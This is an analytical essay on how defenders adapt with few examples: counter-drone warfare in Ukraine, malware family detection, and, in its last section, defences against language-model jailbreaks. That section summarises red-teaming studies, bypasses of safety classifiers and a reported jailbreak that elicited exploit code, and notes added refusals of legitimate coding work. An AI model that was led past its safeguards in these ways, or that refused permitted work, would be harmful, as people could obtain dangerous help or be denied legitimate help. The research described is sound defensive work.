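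Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* reports that jamming, along with guns, missiles and nets, made Russian drones less effective. Russia responded by connecting the drone to its pilot with an optical fibre that unwinds in flight. Commands and video travel through the fibre, so a jammer has no radio link to interrupt. Russia began deploying these drones by mid-2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025). In spring 2025, an elite Russian unit used them in the Kursk region to damage or destroy hundreds of Ukrainian trucks and other vehicles within a few weeks.

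Another answer to jamming is to put a recognition model on the drone. The pilot selects a target while the link still works, and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. The Ukrainian ministry lists this among the most common uses of models trained on the Avengers Labs data.

The advantage of widespread jamming therefore lasted about 18 months before Russia began to field drones that jamming could not stop, and more than two years before those drones had a large effect in Kursk. Armies still needed jammers after both dates because radio-guided drones remained in use. Fibre-optic control has also given its users a long advantage. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says it has severely limited the effect of electronic warfare on drones and made them harder to detect. The Atlantic Council lists responses ranging from shotguns and physical barriers to radar, acoustic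 sensors and experimental AI-assisted detection.

Smaller changes come much faster. The war correspondent David Kirichenko, quoted by the think tank CEPA, says a cycle of adaptation and countermeasure typically takes a few months, but sometimes only a few weeks, as when the Russians try new frequencies. C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact* says drone designs reportedly evolve every six weeks. That figure does not come from a measured sample, and a new design may differ from the last in only one part.

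These estimates differ mainly because they describe different kinds of change. A crew can switch frequencies in an afternoon, but an army that wants to replace radio with fibre has to find suppliers, build new drones and train pilots. A detector trained on particular frequencies may therefore be out of date in weeks, while one that detects radio control in general may last for years.

Collecting more radio recordings cannot help a radio detector find fibre-guided drones, because their control link produces no radio signal. The defender first needs a different sensor, such as a radar or a microphone, and then examples collected with it. A bank has the same problem if it wants a rule about devices but never stored device data.

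### Useful examples when a method lasts six weeks

Suppose the Russians use a new control signal for six weeks, and Ukrainian sensors record 100 examples of it a week. The Ukrainians will have recorded 600 examples, but if labelling and deployment take four weeks, only the 200 from the first two weeks can improve the detector while the signal is in use.

With a constant number of examples a a week, a method that lasts L weeks, and D weeks for labelling and deployment, the number of useful examples is

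useful examples = a × (L − D)

or zero if D is longer than L. Here that is 100 × (6 − 4) = 200.

| Time for labelling and deployment | Useful examples out of 600 | Average time each stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 500 | 2.5 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 400 | 2 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 200 | 1 week |
| 6 weeks | 0 | None |

Doubling the number of recordings would also raise the useful total from 200 to 400, but each would still be useful for only a week on average. Halving the delay gives the same total and lets the defender use each recording for twice as long on average.

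Suppose the detector needs 50 examples. The sensors collect them in half a week, the update goes into service after four and a half weeks, and it works for the remaining week and a half. A detector that needed only one example would work for almost two weeks. If the Ukrainians instead kept the 50-example detector and cut the delay to two weeks, it would work for three and a half. When attacks are frequent, shortening the delay helps more than reducing the number of examples needed, as with the bank's losses while it waited for fraud labels.

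The same delay hardly matters for pictures of vehicles. If a type of tank looks much the same for ten years, a four-week delay means that less than 1% of the footage arrives too late to use. Frames from 2022 can still help a model recognise that tank in 2026, so a company that joins Avengers Labs today can benefit from four years of pictures.

Old signal recordings can mislead a detector. Suppose the archive contains 5,000 recordings of drones using the old signal and 200 of drones using the new one. If a developer pools them, the new signal makes up less than 4% of the training data, and the detector may learn to treat the old frequency as a sign of a drone. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues dealt with a similar imbalance by training a separate classifier on the labels that arrived promptly. The old recordings are still worth keeping in case the Russians return to that frequency.

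The appearance of vehicles also changes. Russian crews have covered some tanks with metal roofs and cages against drones, which can make them look more like sheds than tanks. The camera can change as well. According to CEPA, when Russian vehicles used fog to enter the city of Pokrovsk, the Ukrainians began to replace ordinary cameras with thermal ones on a significant share of their small drones. A thermal camera shows heat, so even an unaltered tank looks different, and a model trained only on daylight pictures would need new examples. Avengers Labs already has some thermal footage, which should shorten the wait for them.

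### Two attempts to learn a signal in the field

DARPA had started working to shorten the delay long before the full-scale war in Ukraine. Its Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) programme began in 2010 and dealt with enemy radio communications, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) followed in 2012 for radars.

A conventional electronic warfare system compares each signal with a library of known ones and uses the response that engineers have prepared for it. If the signal is not in the library, specialists have to analyse recordings in a laboratory and develop a response, which DARPA said could take months. Modern radios and radars can change their behaviour through software, so the opponent may be using a different signal by then. BLADE and ARC were meant to analyse a new signal and develop a response in the field, while the signal was still in use.

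In outline, both programmes aimed to build a system that repeats the same cycle. It separates an unfamiliar signal from the others around it, estimates what the transmitter is doing and chooses a response. It then observes how the transmitter reacts and uses that to choose the next response. The reaction takes the place of a label, so the system doesn't have to wait for a specialist to supply one.

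However, an enemy's reaction is an unreliable label for whether a response worked. If a transmitter goes silent, the response may have worked, or the operator may have finished his message. Stripe cannot know what would have happened to a payment it blocked, and it is similarly hard to know what an enemy radio would have done if left alone. An opponent who understands the system could also pretend to be affected.

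Few-example learning is more likely to work here than in predicting a surprise attack, because radar engineers know a lot about signals they have never seen. For example, a radar that measures distance has to send out energy and receive some of it back. These physical constraints rule out many possibilities in advance, as the shortlist of six attributes did for the bank. But they would not have helped ARC or BLADE against a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link.

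Few results have been published. BAE Systems, one of the ARC contractors, said in 2016 that its technology had characterised and countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test, where the simulated opponent reacted to what the system did, but it gave no success rate. Lockheed Martin, which worked on BLADE, also seems to have published no figures that would let an outsider judge the method. A useful test would hide one family of signals during development, then measure how many observations the system needed to counter it and how often it failed. DARPA may have run such tests and kept them secret, since the results would show an opponent which changes cause the most trouble.

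### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, small Ukrainian drones took off from trucks parked near several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, and attacked long-range bombers standing in the open. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had spent about 18 months preparing the attack, which it called Spiderweb. It said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Russia no longer builds some of these bombers, so it cannot easily replace them.

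According to press reports, the Ukrainians had trained the drones' recognition software on Soviet-era bombers in a museum. The attackers had plenty of time to study their target because the shape of the aircraft had not changed for decades. The Russian guards had no earlier attack of this kind to study.

After the attack, Russia's defenders had evidence from 117 drones but only one example of the method, so they could not tell which features the next attack would share. It might involve trucks again, or shipping containers, or a rented barn near the runway. A rule against trucks like those the SBU used would stop little except a repeat of the same attack, but treating every truck in Russia as suspect would flag millions of innocent drivers. Russian police did stop and search trucks after the attack, and long queues formed on some roads.

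The more durable responses did not depend on recognising the next attack. Russian commanders moved bombers to other bases, including distant ones, and work on aircraft shelters continued. No public account suggests that retraining a detector played a significant part. In the formula for losses, a better detector reduces k, the number of examples the defender needs, while dispersal and shelters reduce c, the damage from each attack. If commanders divide 40 bombers evenly among four bases and attackers can reach two of them, 20 aircraft are at risk. If they divide the same 40 among ten bases and attackers can still reach only two, eight are at risk, however the drones are launched.

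Dispersal requires guards, fuel and mechanics at each base. It also takes time, and other countries had very little time to learn from Russia's loss. On 13 June, 12 days after Spiderweb, Israel attacked Iran, partly with drones that its agents had smuggled into the country.

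## Malware detection: learning a new family from a few samples

Antivirus companies usually have more examples to learn from than Russia's defenders had after Spiderweb, because criminals send the same malicious program, or malware, to as many computers as they can. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) cites an industry count of more than 300,000 malicious Windows files a day. Many are altered copies of malware the companies already know.

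A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share code and behaviour, often because the same people wrote them. Criminals can easily change how a file looks, for example by rearranging its contents or adding useless code. Rewriting the part that steals passwords or encrypts documents takes much more work, so that part tends to stay the same. Samples from one family therefore often share the necessary attributes and differ in the accidental ones, as the learner needed in the earlier bank example. This makes them well suited to few-shot learning.

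### Making a new class from ten files

The FARM system sorts Windows malware into families and adds new families as they appear. It starts from a standard description of each file, made up of 1,830 numbers that cover features such as how often each byte value occurs and which software libraries the program uses. A neural network compresses these into an embedding of 32 numbers, which gives the file a position in a 32-dimensional space.

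Guldemir and colleagues trained the network on about 3,200 files from eight families. The training procedure takes three files at a time: a and p from one family, and n from another. It calculates

loss = max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α)

where D is the squared distance between two embeddings and α is a required margin. If D(a, p) is 4, D(a, n) is 5 and the margin is 2, the loss is 1, and the procedure adjusts the network to bring a and p closer together or push n away. If D(a, n) is 7, the loss is zero and these three files require no change. A second part of the loss requires that the network be able to reconstruct the original description from the embedding, so that it keeps information beyond what separates the eight families.

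FARM then looks for dense groups of files within each known family and draws a boundary around the centre of each group. It assigns a new file to a family if the file falls inside one of that family's boundaries, and otherwise stores it in a buffer of unfamiliar files. Once the buffer holds at least ten files, a clustering program searches it for a dense group of ten or more. The mean of that group's embeddings becomes the prototype of a new class, and FARM assigns later files to the class with the nearest prototype. Adding a class this way does not require retraining the network. Someone still has to establish whether the group is a new family or a new version of an old one.

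The researchers tested how many examples a prototype needs by using families that the network had not been trained on. They gave it a few labelled files from each family and had it sort other files among them.

| New families to choose from | 1 example each | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.8% | 86.2% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 74.5% | 76.8% | 77.8% |

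One example already gives better accuracy than guessing among the eight families, which would be right 12.5% of the time. Four more examples add almost ten percentage points, but going from ten to 20 adds only one. The average of ten files is probably close to the family's true centre, so more files hardly move it. Most of the remaining errors come from families that overlap in the embedding, and only a better embedding can separate them.

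The results for the full system support this explanation. Guldemir and colleagues introduced eight unseen families one at a time, with 500 files from each. They retrained the network once FARM had collected at least 100 files from a new family. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Unseen family | Files recognised as unfamiliar | F1 with a prototype | F1 after retraining |
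|---|---|---|---|
| imali | 100% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| wannacry | 100% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| lydra | 95% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| onlinegames | 96% | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| zlob | 83% | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| virut | 86% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| hupigon | 93% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| vobfus | 20% | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Average | 84% | 0.85 | 0.94 |

FARM did worst on vobfus, a program that often installs malware from two of the training families, fareit and zbot. The network placed most vobfus files close to those two families, so FARM classified them as known malware. When the researchers retrained the network without fareit and zbot, vobfus formed a separate group. This mistake matters little to a company that only wants to block malware, because it would block the file under either name. But it delays recognition of the new family. If only one in five vobfus files reaches the buffer, FARM needs about 50 files to collect ten.

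### How new the test families were

The files came from BenchMFC, a collection of over 223,000 malware samples from 526 families, gathered between 2012 and 2022. The test families were absent from training, but they resembled the training families more than a truly new attack might. All 16 families were Windows malware, described by the same attributes, and common enough to supply 500 files each. The researchers also left out packed files, in which the malicious code is compressed or encrypted until the program runs. Packing is a common disguise and can hide many of the attributes that FARM uses.

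The tests contained no harmless files either, so they showed that FARM can tell one malware family from another, but not that it can find malware among ordinary programs. The second task is harder in one important respect, because a new accounting program might also fall outside every known group. The published results do not show how often that would happen.

### A model that labels its own data

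FARM needs ten similar files before it reacts. Another approach is to update the detector every month with new files, using its own predictions as labels (pseudo-labelling) until better ones are available. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) tested a version of this on Android apps, Windows programs and PDF files.

ADAPT accepts a prediction as a label only if the model is confident enough. On one of the Android datasets, the basic threshold was between 0.63 and 0.70 for calling an app malicious and between 0.96 and 0.98 for calling it harmless. The thresholds differ because malware authors try to make their programs look harmless, while honest developers have no reason to make theirs look malicious. Each month ADAPT adjusts both thresholds to the model's average confidence:

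new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × basic threshold

Suppose the basic malware threshold is 0.70, λ is 0.5, and the average confidence in that month's malware predictions falls to 0.60. The new threshold is 0.65, so ADAPT can still learn from malware that has started to look less like earlier samples. ADAPT next creates artificial examples by exchanging some attributes between files of the same class and by blending pairs of files, which makes the model less overconfident. It then retrains the model on the original labels, the new pseudo-labels and the artificial examples.

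For each dataset, the table shows the share of malware missed by the best ADAPT model, by the same type of model without updates, and by one retrained on true labels.

| Test data | No updates | ADAPT | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–21 | 65.6% | 56.6% | 41.2% |
| Android apps, 2013–18 | 49.9% | 29.4% | 14.4% |
| Windows programs, 2020 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 11.4% | 8.7% | 10.1% |
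| PDF files, 2012 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

ADAPT removed a useful share of the errors without any new human labels. On the Android data, where malware changed most, it still missed far more malware than a model given true labels. It beat models given true labels on two of the other datasets, probably because those models did not use artificial examples.

Pseudo-labelling can also make a detector worse, which is called self-poisoning. Suppose the model gives a new malicious app a score of 0.99 for being harmless. ADAPT adds the app to the training data as a harmless example, and next month's model gives similar apps even higher harmless scores. Errors in the other direction, where harmless files are labelled as malware, build up too. One older self-labelling method ended up flagging 92% of harmless files in the 2018 Windows data. ADAPT avoided anything so severe, but the false-positive rate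 of one of its models rose from 1.0% to 2.3% on the older Android data, especially after about four years. Alam and colleagues did not test attackers who deliberately plant misleading files in the incoming data.

A few human labels helped much more. On the 2020–21 Android data, having analysts label the 50 apps the model was least sure about each month, roughly 4% of the total, reduced the share of missed malware to 29%. ADAPT lowered it only slightly further, to 28%. When analysts labelled 50 randomly chosen apps a month instead, the model missed 48%.

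### Waiting for the true label

Malware labels often arrive late. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) cites delays of ten days to more than two years. Early labels can also be wrong. Many researchers get labels from services that run a file through dozens of antivirus programs, and the programs' verdicts may take weeks or months to settle. *SEED* (2026) describes a detector that waits one, three or 11 months before it stores new samples for repeated training, because reusing wrong labels amplifies the errors. A defender who needs labels quickly may therefore have to accept less reliable ones.

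Ignoring the delay in correcting labels makes a malware detector look better than it is. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) reports that a detector appeared to catch 91% of malware when its training labels included later corrections, but caught 72% with only the labels available at the time, both at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

Botacin and Gomes (2025), in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, measured how delayed labels affect users. They counted each malicious file once for every period in which it stayed undetected and called the total exposure. One file missed for 20 periods therefore adds twice as much exposure as ten files missed for one period each. They ran a detector on Android apps in 250 periods of 500 apps and retrained it when its errors suggested that malware had changed. With immediate labels, retraining cut exposure by about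 half. Exposure was 50% higher than with immediate labels when labels arrived 81 periods late, or 61 periods late with a different method of detecting change. Beyond those delays, retraining brought no benefit. The periods are steps in a simulation, so they can't be converted directly into days.

Much of the delay comes from files queuing to be labelled. To label a suspicious file, a company may run it in a sandbox and record what it does, or ask an analyst to study it. Botacin and Gomes cite about 80 cases a day for human analysts. They varied how many apps a sandbox could check in each period, and tested whether a second model could provisionally label apps still in the queue. The table compares the exposure in each setup with the exposure when the sandbox checks all 500 apps.

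| Apps checked per period | Sandbox alone | With provisional labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% higher | 43% higher |
| 50 | 39% higher | 37% higher |
| 200 | 14% higher | 22% higher |
| 300 | 4% higher | 24% higher |
| 500 | No difference | 11% higher |

Provisional labels helped when the sandbox could check very few apps, but they did harm when it could check many, because the second model's mistakes then replaced labels that would soon have been correct.

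AI agents may be able to shorten the queue of files waiting for expert review. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an agent that takes a program apart with the tools a human analyst would use and decides whether it is malicious. On public collections of Windows drivers, it found 83% of the malware, and 98% of the files it flagged were malicious. On about 4,000 difficult files from the review queue, 89% of the files it flagged were malicious, but it found only 26% of the malware, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Newer language models may do better, but at that rate analysts would still have had to find about three-quarters of the malware themselves.

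### Bad Rabbit: nine victims in 14 minutes

Antivirus companies can sometimes get a usable label within minutes. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how this happened with Bad Rabbit, a ransomware program that spread mainly in Russia and Ukraine. At 11:17 a.m. on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded it from a malicious website, thinking it was an update for Flash, a video and animation player. Microsoft's antivirus software flagged the file as suspicious and sent a copy to the company's cloud service, where a neural network gave it an 81.6% probability of being malware. The service was set to block files only at 90% or above, so the ransomware ran.

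Meanwhile, the service ran its copy in a sandbox and recorded the changes the file made. A model that used these records as well as the file's contents gave a 90.7% probability that it was malware, just enough to block it. By then, Bad Rabbit had infected eight more customers. At 11:31, the service blocked it for a tenth customer, in Ukraine. From then on, the service could recognise the file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents, without analysing it again.

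Microsoft could do this without retraining a model on Bad Rabbit because its models had already learned from earlier malware what ransomware does, and the sandbox gave them more information about one file. The hash then protected other customers, but only against exact copies, because changing the file changes its hash. A customer who received an altered version would have depended on the models again, or on the more specific detection that Microsoft released later.

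A lower threshold could have saved the first victim. By the formula for Stripe's merchants, a threshold of 90% makes sense only if wrongly blocking a harmless program does nine times as much harm as letting malware run. That ratio seems far too high for one computer, but the cloud service applies its verdict to every customer, so one mistake about a popular program could stop it on millions of machines. The model's probabilities may also have been inaccurate for new files. Microsoft lets organisations choose a lower threshold if they accept more false alarms.

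When a malware family is already known, even the first target of a new campaign may be protected. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) reports that a new campaign by Emotet, a family the company already knew, tried to attack more than a thousand customers within 30 minutes and that the software blocked every attempt, including the first. Microsoft chose this example for its own blog, so it does not show how often protection arrives this fast.

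### When there is only one target

Bad Rabbit's first nine victims supplied the time and the sample that protected everyone after them. If a file reaches N customers and infects m of them before the company can block it, the share protected is

share protected = (N − m) / N

If nine customers are infected before the antivirus company learns to detect a program, it can still protect 99.1% of 1,000 customers but only 10% of ten. If the attacker writes the program for a single company, that company is infected before the antivirus company has a sample to learn from. Learning quickly then protects nobody, unless the attacker uses the program again.

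Someone who attacks only one company can also prepare more carefully. He can buy the antivirus software that the company uses and alter his file until the software on his own machine lets it through. If his program erases itself after the attack, the antivirus company may never receive a copy. Even if it did, FARM would keep the file in its buffer indefinitely, because FARM needs ten similar files to form a class. ADAPT might do worse by labelling a well-disguised file harmless and adding it to its training data.

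Knowledge of earlier malware still helps if the attacker reuses old code. Alam and colleagues trained a model on ten Windows families and tested it on files from families that were not in its training data. The model classified only 7% to 10% of these files as harmless and assigned the rest to malicious families it had been trained on. But the test used the most common new families of each month. An attacker who writes a program for a single target has more reason to avoid anything that resembles known malware, and can spend more time on it.

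A company that expects such an attack therefore needs defences that work without a sample. It can allow only approved programs to run. Microsoft notes that Bad Rabbit could not run on Windows 10 S, which accepted programs only from Microsoft's store. The company can also limit the damage after an attack has begun. In a more recent case, Microsoft says its software stopped an attack on a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, by automatically isolating the machine from the network within 128 seconds. The attacker had already reached that computer, but isolation can keep an attacker from moving on to others. Isolation after two minutes is too late to stop an attacker who needs only one minute to copy a password or wipe a disk.

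## Jailbreaks: blocking a method after one example

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Attackers post jailbreaks online and reuse them, so developers often face many variants of one method, as antivirus companies do with malware families. Unlike antivirus companies, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep a copy of any attack, even one used only once, because every prompt passes through those servers. It can also put a new filter in front of the model without waiting for customers to install anything. It loses both advantages if people can download the model and run it themselves.

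Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer could block a jailbreak method after seeing it succeed once. They noted that attackers had publicly broken leading defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly block each new method, rather than seek a perfect defence.

### From one attack to a thousand variants

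Suppose a user gets a chatbot to explain how to steal someone's identity. The developer finds the harmful answer in a later review and now has one labelled example. It gives the prompt to another language model, which summarises the method and then writes new prompts that use it to ask for other forbidden things. Peng and colleagues generated up to 1,000 of these variants for each method. The developer then uses the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts to retrain a classifier that checks every prompt before the chatbot receives it, and adjusts the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

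The researchers built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, from six published attack methods. They applied each method to three non-overlapping sets of 100 harmful requests. The defender learned from examples in the first set. The second set tested the same methods, and the third tested an altered version of each, as if attackers had adjusted it to get round the new filter. The attacks targeted OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller models, one from Meta and one from Mistral. Peng and colleagues compared five defences, all of which used the generated variants.

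| Defence | How it uses the attacks and variants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains a language model to flag similar prompts | Best on the same methods and on altered versions |
| Text patterns | Blocks prompts that match patterns written by a language model | Strong on the same methods, much weaker on altered versions |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple model on embeddings of the prompts | Also weakened considerably on altered versions |
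| Classifier with examples | Shows an existing classifier the five most similar attacks alongside each new prompt | Lost less of its effect on altered versions |
| Added reminder | Adds text to each prompt reminding the chatbot of its principles | Sometimes did better on altered versions, but gained little from more variants |

After one example of each method, the retrained classifier cut the attackers' success rate more than 240-fold on the same methods and more than 15-fold on altered versions. If 500 of 1,000 attempts succeeded before retraining, about two would succeed afterwards with the same method and about 32 with an altered one.

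These results cover only variants of known attacks. The classifier had seen an example of each of the six methods before the test, so the benchmark does not show how it would handle a new one. The test sets are also fairly small, so a method that failed in all 100 attempts could still have a success rate of about 3%, by the rule of three.

Peng and colleagues measured the effect on honest users with WildChat, a public collection of questions people had asked ChatGPT, filtered to remove inappropriate ones. All five defences led to more refusals of these questions, by a margin the researchers consider acceptable. The retrained classifier had the smallest effect, which suggests that it had learned to recognise attacks instead of just becoming stricter. But its harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, which the researchers think partly explains the result. People who write differently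 from WildChat's users might see more refusals.

### What the single example contributed

When Peng and colleagues retrained the best defence without variants, attackers succeeded in about 12% of attempts, averaged over the same methods and the altered versions, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier had the full set of variants. The researchers kept the training set the same size by repeating the observed jailbreak, so the improvement came from the variety of the training prompts rather than their number.

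The bank in the earlier example also needed varied frauds rather than six runs of one script. Here a language model supplied the variety by keeping the jailbreak's method and changing the request and the wording. It could do this because it had already learned in training to recognise an approach and apply it to a new subject. The classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, could already recognise harmful prompts. These two models therefore needed only one jailbreak to learn which method to look for, much as FARM needed only a few files to recognise a new malware family.

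Better language models wrote somewhat more useful variants. Among models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, variants from the strongest left attackers with about 40% fewer successes than variants from the weakest, though the improvement was not steady. Generating 1,000 variants per method instead of none reduced successes by almost 90%.

Many of the variants were poor. One that should have asked for instructions for a bomb instead asked how to build a device to warn a community of an emergency. The classifier trained on prompts like this as if they were attacks. A language model can also misidentify which parts of an attack are essential. If all 1,000 variants share a feature that attackers can easily change, the classifier may rely on it. This probably explains some of the gap between the 240-fold and 15-fold reductions.

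Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, and attackers have developed stronger methods. The exact figures are therefore specific to 2024, but the benefit of adding variety should apply more widely.

### Ten months of real jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly jailbreaks change in ordinary use. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts covering February to December 2023. Some of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers sampled these in proportion to their votes each day, to imitate how a popular jailbreak spreads.

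A classifier trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues let a classifier retrain itself every week on its own predictions, as ADAPT did with malware. Over the whole period, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. Self-training worked as well as weekly retraining with human labels for every past prompt. The researchers explain that widely shared jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the classifier to recognise the next version.

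The method fails when an attack is completely new, because the classifier labels it harmless and learns nothing from it. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that tests whether a suspicious prompt can make a language model answer other questions known to be harmful, regardless of what the prompt looks like. This system needs no labelled jailbreaks, and it found some new attacks that the self-trained classifier missed.

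But the second system also raised false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak, then out of a million prompts it would catch about 96 of the 100 jailbreaks and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless prompts. Retraining a classifier automatically on those labels would do more harm than good, so the researchers suggest using the system to flag possible new attacks for an analyst.

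They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. The slow change they measured came from people copying a popular jailbreak, and a determined attacker could change methods much faster.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains classifiers to recognise forbidden content before anyone has attacked them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, which starts with a constitution, a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the list might allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes many prompts and answers in each category, then rewrites them in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier trained on this material checks users' prompts,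 and another checks the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

If a new threat appears, the developers can add a rule and generate new training data, even without an example of an attack. Checking answers also helps against unfamiliar methods, because two very different prompts may produce much the same forbidden instructions. But the rules must cover the right subjects, and the classifier still has to recognise a forbidden answer in an unusual form.

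Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a subject. They argue that someone without expertise would need many detailed and reliable answers to make a chemical or biological weapon, so a jailbreak that works on one question gives limited help. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. It offered them up to $15,000 to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The researchers traced one apparent success to a software error, which let some text reach the user after the classifier had flagged it.

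The prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own summary, reports that a later version reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. This version raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a model protected by classifiers. The 339 participants who passed at least one of the test's eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had left the classifiers unchanged so that everyone tested the same system. In normal use, Anthropic said, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered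 the classifiers, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. Participants also had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would not have. The test showed how long a fixed defence lasted under conditions that favoured attackers, but did not measure how quickly Anthropic could have repaired it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the next generation. A check that needs little computation screens every exchange using the chatbot's internal activity and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. More false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it passes flagged exchanges on instead of refusing them. The table compares Anthropic's published results for the two generations.

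| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless questions | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Time spent attacking it | 3,700 hours (public test) | 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 1 | 0 |

The reductions in refusals and computing are large. The second generation would refuse about 500 in a million harmless questions, compared with 3,800 for the first. Testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of improvement. If they still found one every 3,700 hours on average, they would have about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Anthropic also reports that testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, its lowest rate so far, although that rate depends on the attackers' skill and what they tried.

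Attackers who can keep testing a fixed defence and adjusting to its responses have usually found a way through, and they may do so quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026.

### Fable 5: one report and a new classifier

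In June 2026, Anthropic had to learn from one reported jailbreak method. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers intended to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the classifiers and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone.

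Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. Peng and colleagues obtained a similar reduction of 99.6% for unaltered methods, but 93.6% for altered versions. Anthropic has not published a figure for altered versions of the technique.

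The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Peng and colleagues had found only a small increase in refusals, but they tested general chatbot questions. Finding a security flaw is often legitimate work, and a programmer may use the same words as an attacker. To make false alarms less disruptive, Anthropic passes the blocked request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets help.

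Anthropic says the Amazon researchers' technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. CNAS wrote on 26 June that the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute and that the government had acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem. The 18 days between the order and its removal therefore included this dispute as well as work on the classifier and tests by government researchers. Anthropic has not said when the classifier was ready, so the case does not show how long retraining took.

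During those 18 days, the suspension blocked the reported technique and every other attack on Fable 5, but it also blocked every honest user. A less drastic option is to block a broad category at first and narrow the filter later. For biology, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules to allow harmless uses. This approach suits a defender with few examples of attacks, because afterwards the defender mostly has to learn which harmless requests to allow, and users supply plenty of those.

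### Noticing an attack and releasing a fix

A jailbreak that works once may go unnoticed. Peng and colleagues assumed that a later review would identify harmful answers, and used another language model to judge which attacks had succeeded. Once a model is deployed, its developer has to find those answers among millions of others before it can learn from them.

The formula for the bank's losses shows how much the number of examples and the delay matter for jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak spreads online and succeeds 500 times a day. If the developer notices after three days and takes one more to update its classifier, its model will have given 2,001 harmful answers, including the one the classifier learned from. The total would be 2,050 if the classifier needed 50 examples instead of one. With one example, but with the developer noticing after one day instead of three, the total would be 1,001.

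Outside researchers can help by reporting jailbreaks before criminals use them. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that most AI laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic opened a jailbreak disclosure programme for Fable 5 after the suspension. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may report the same method to other developers. Those developers could then block it before being attacked themselves, just as merchants on Stripe's network can learn from one another's losses. But Anthropic does not pay for the reports, and the programme covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks.

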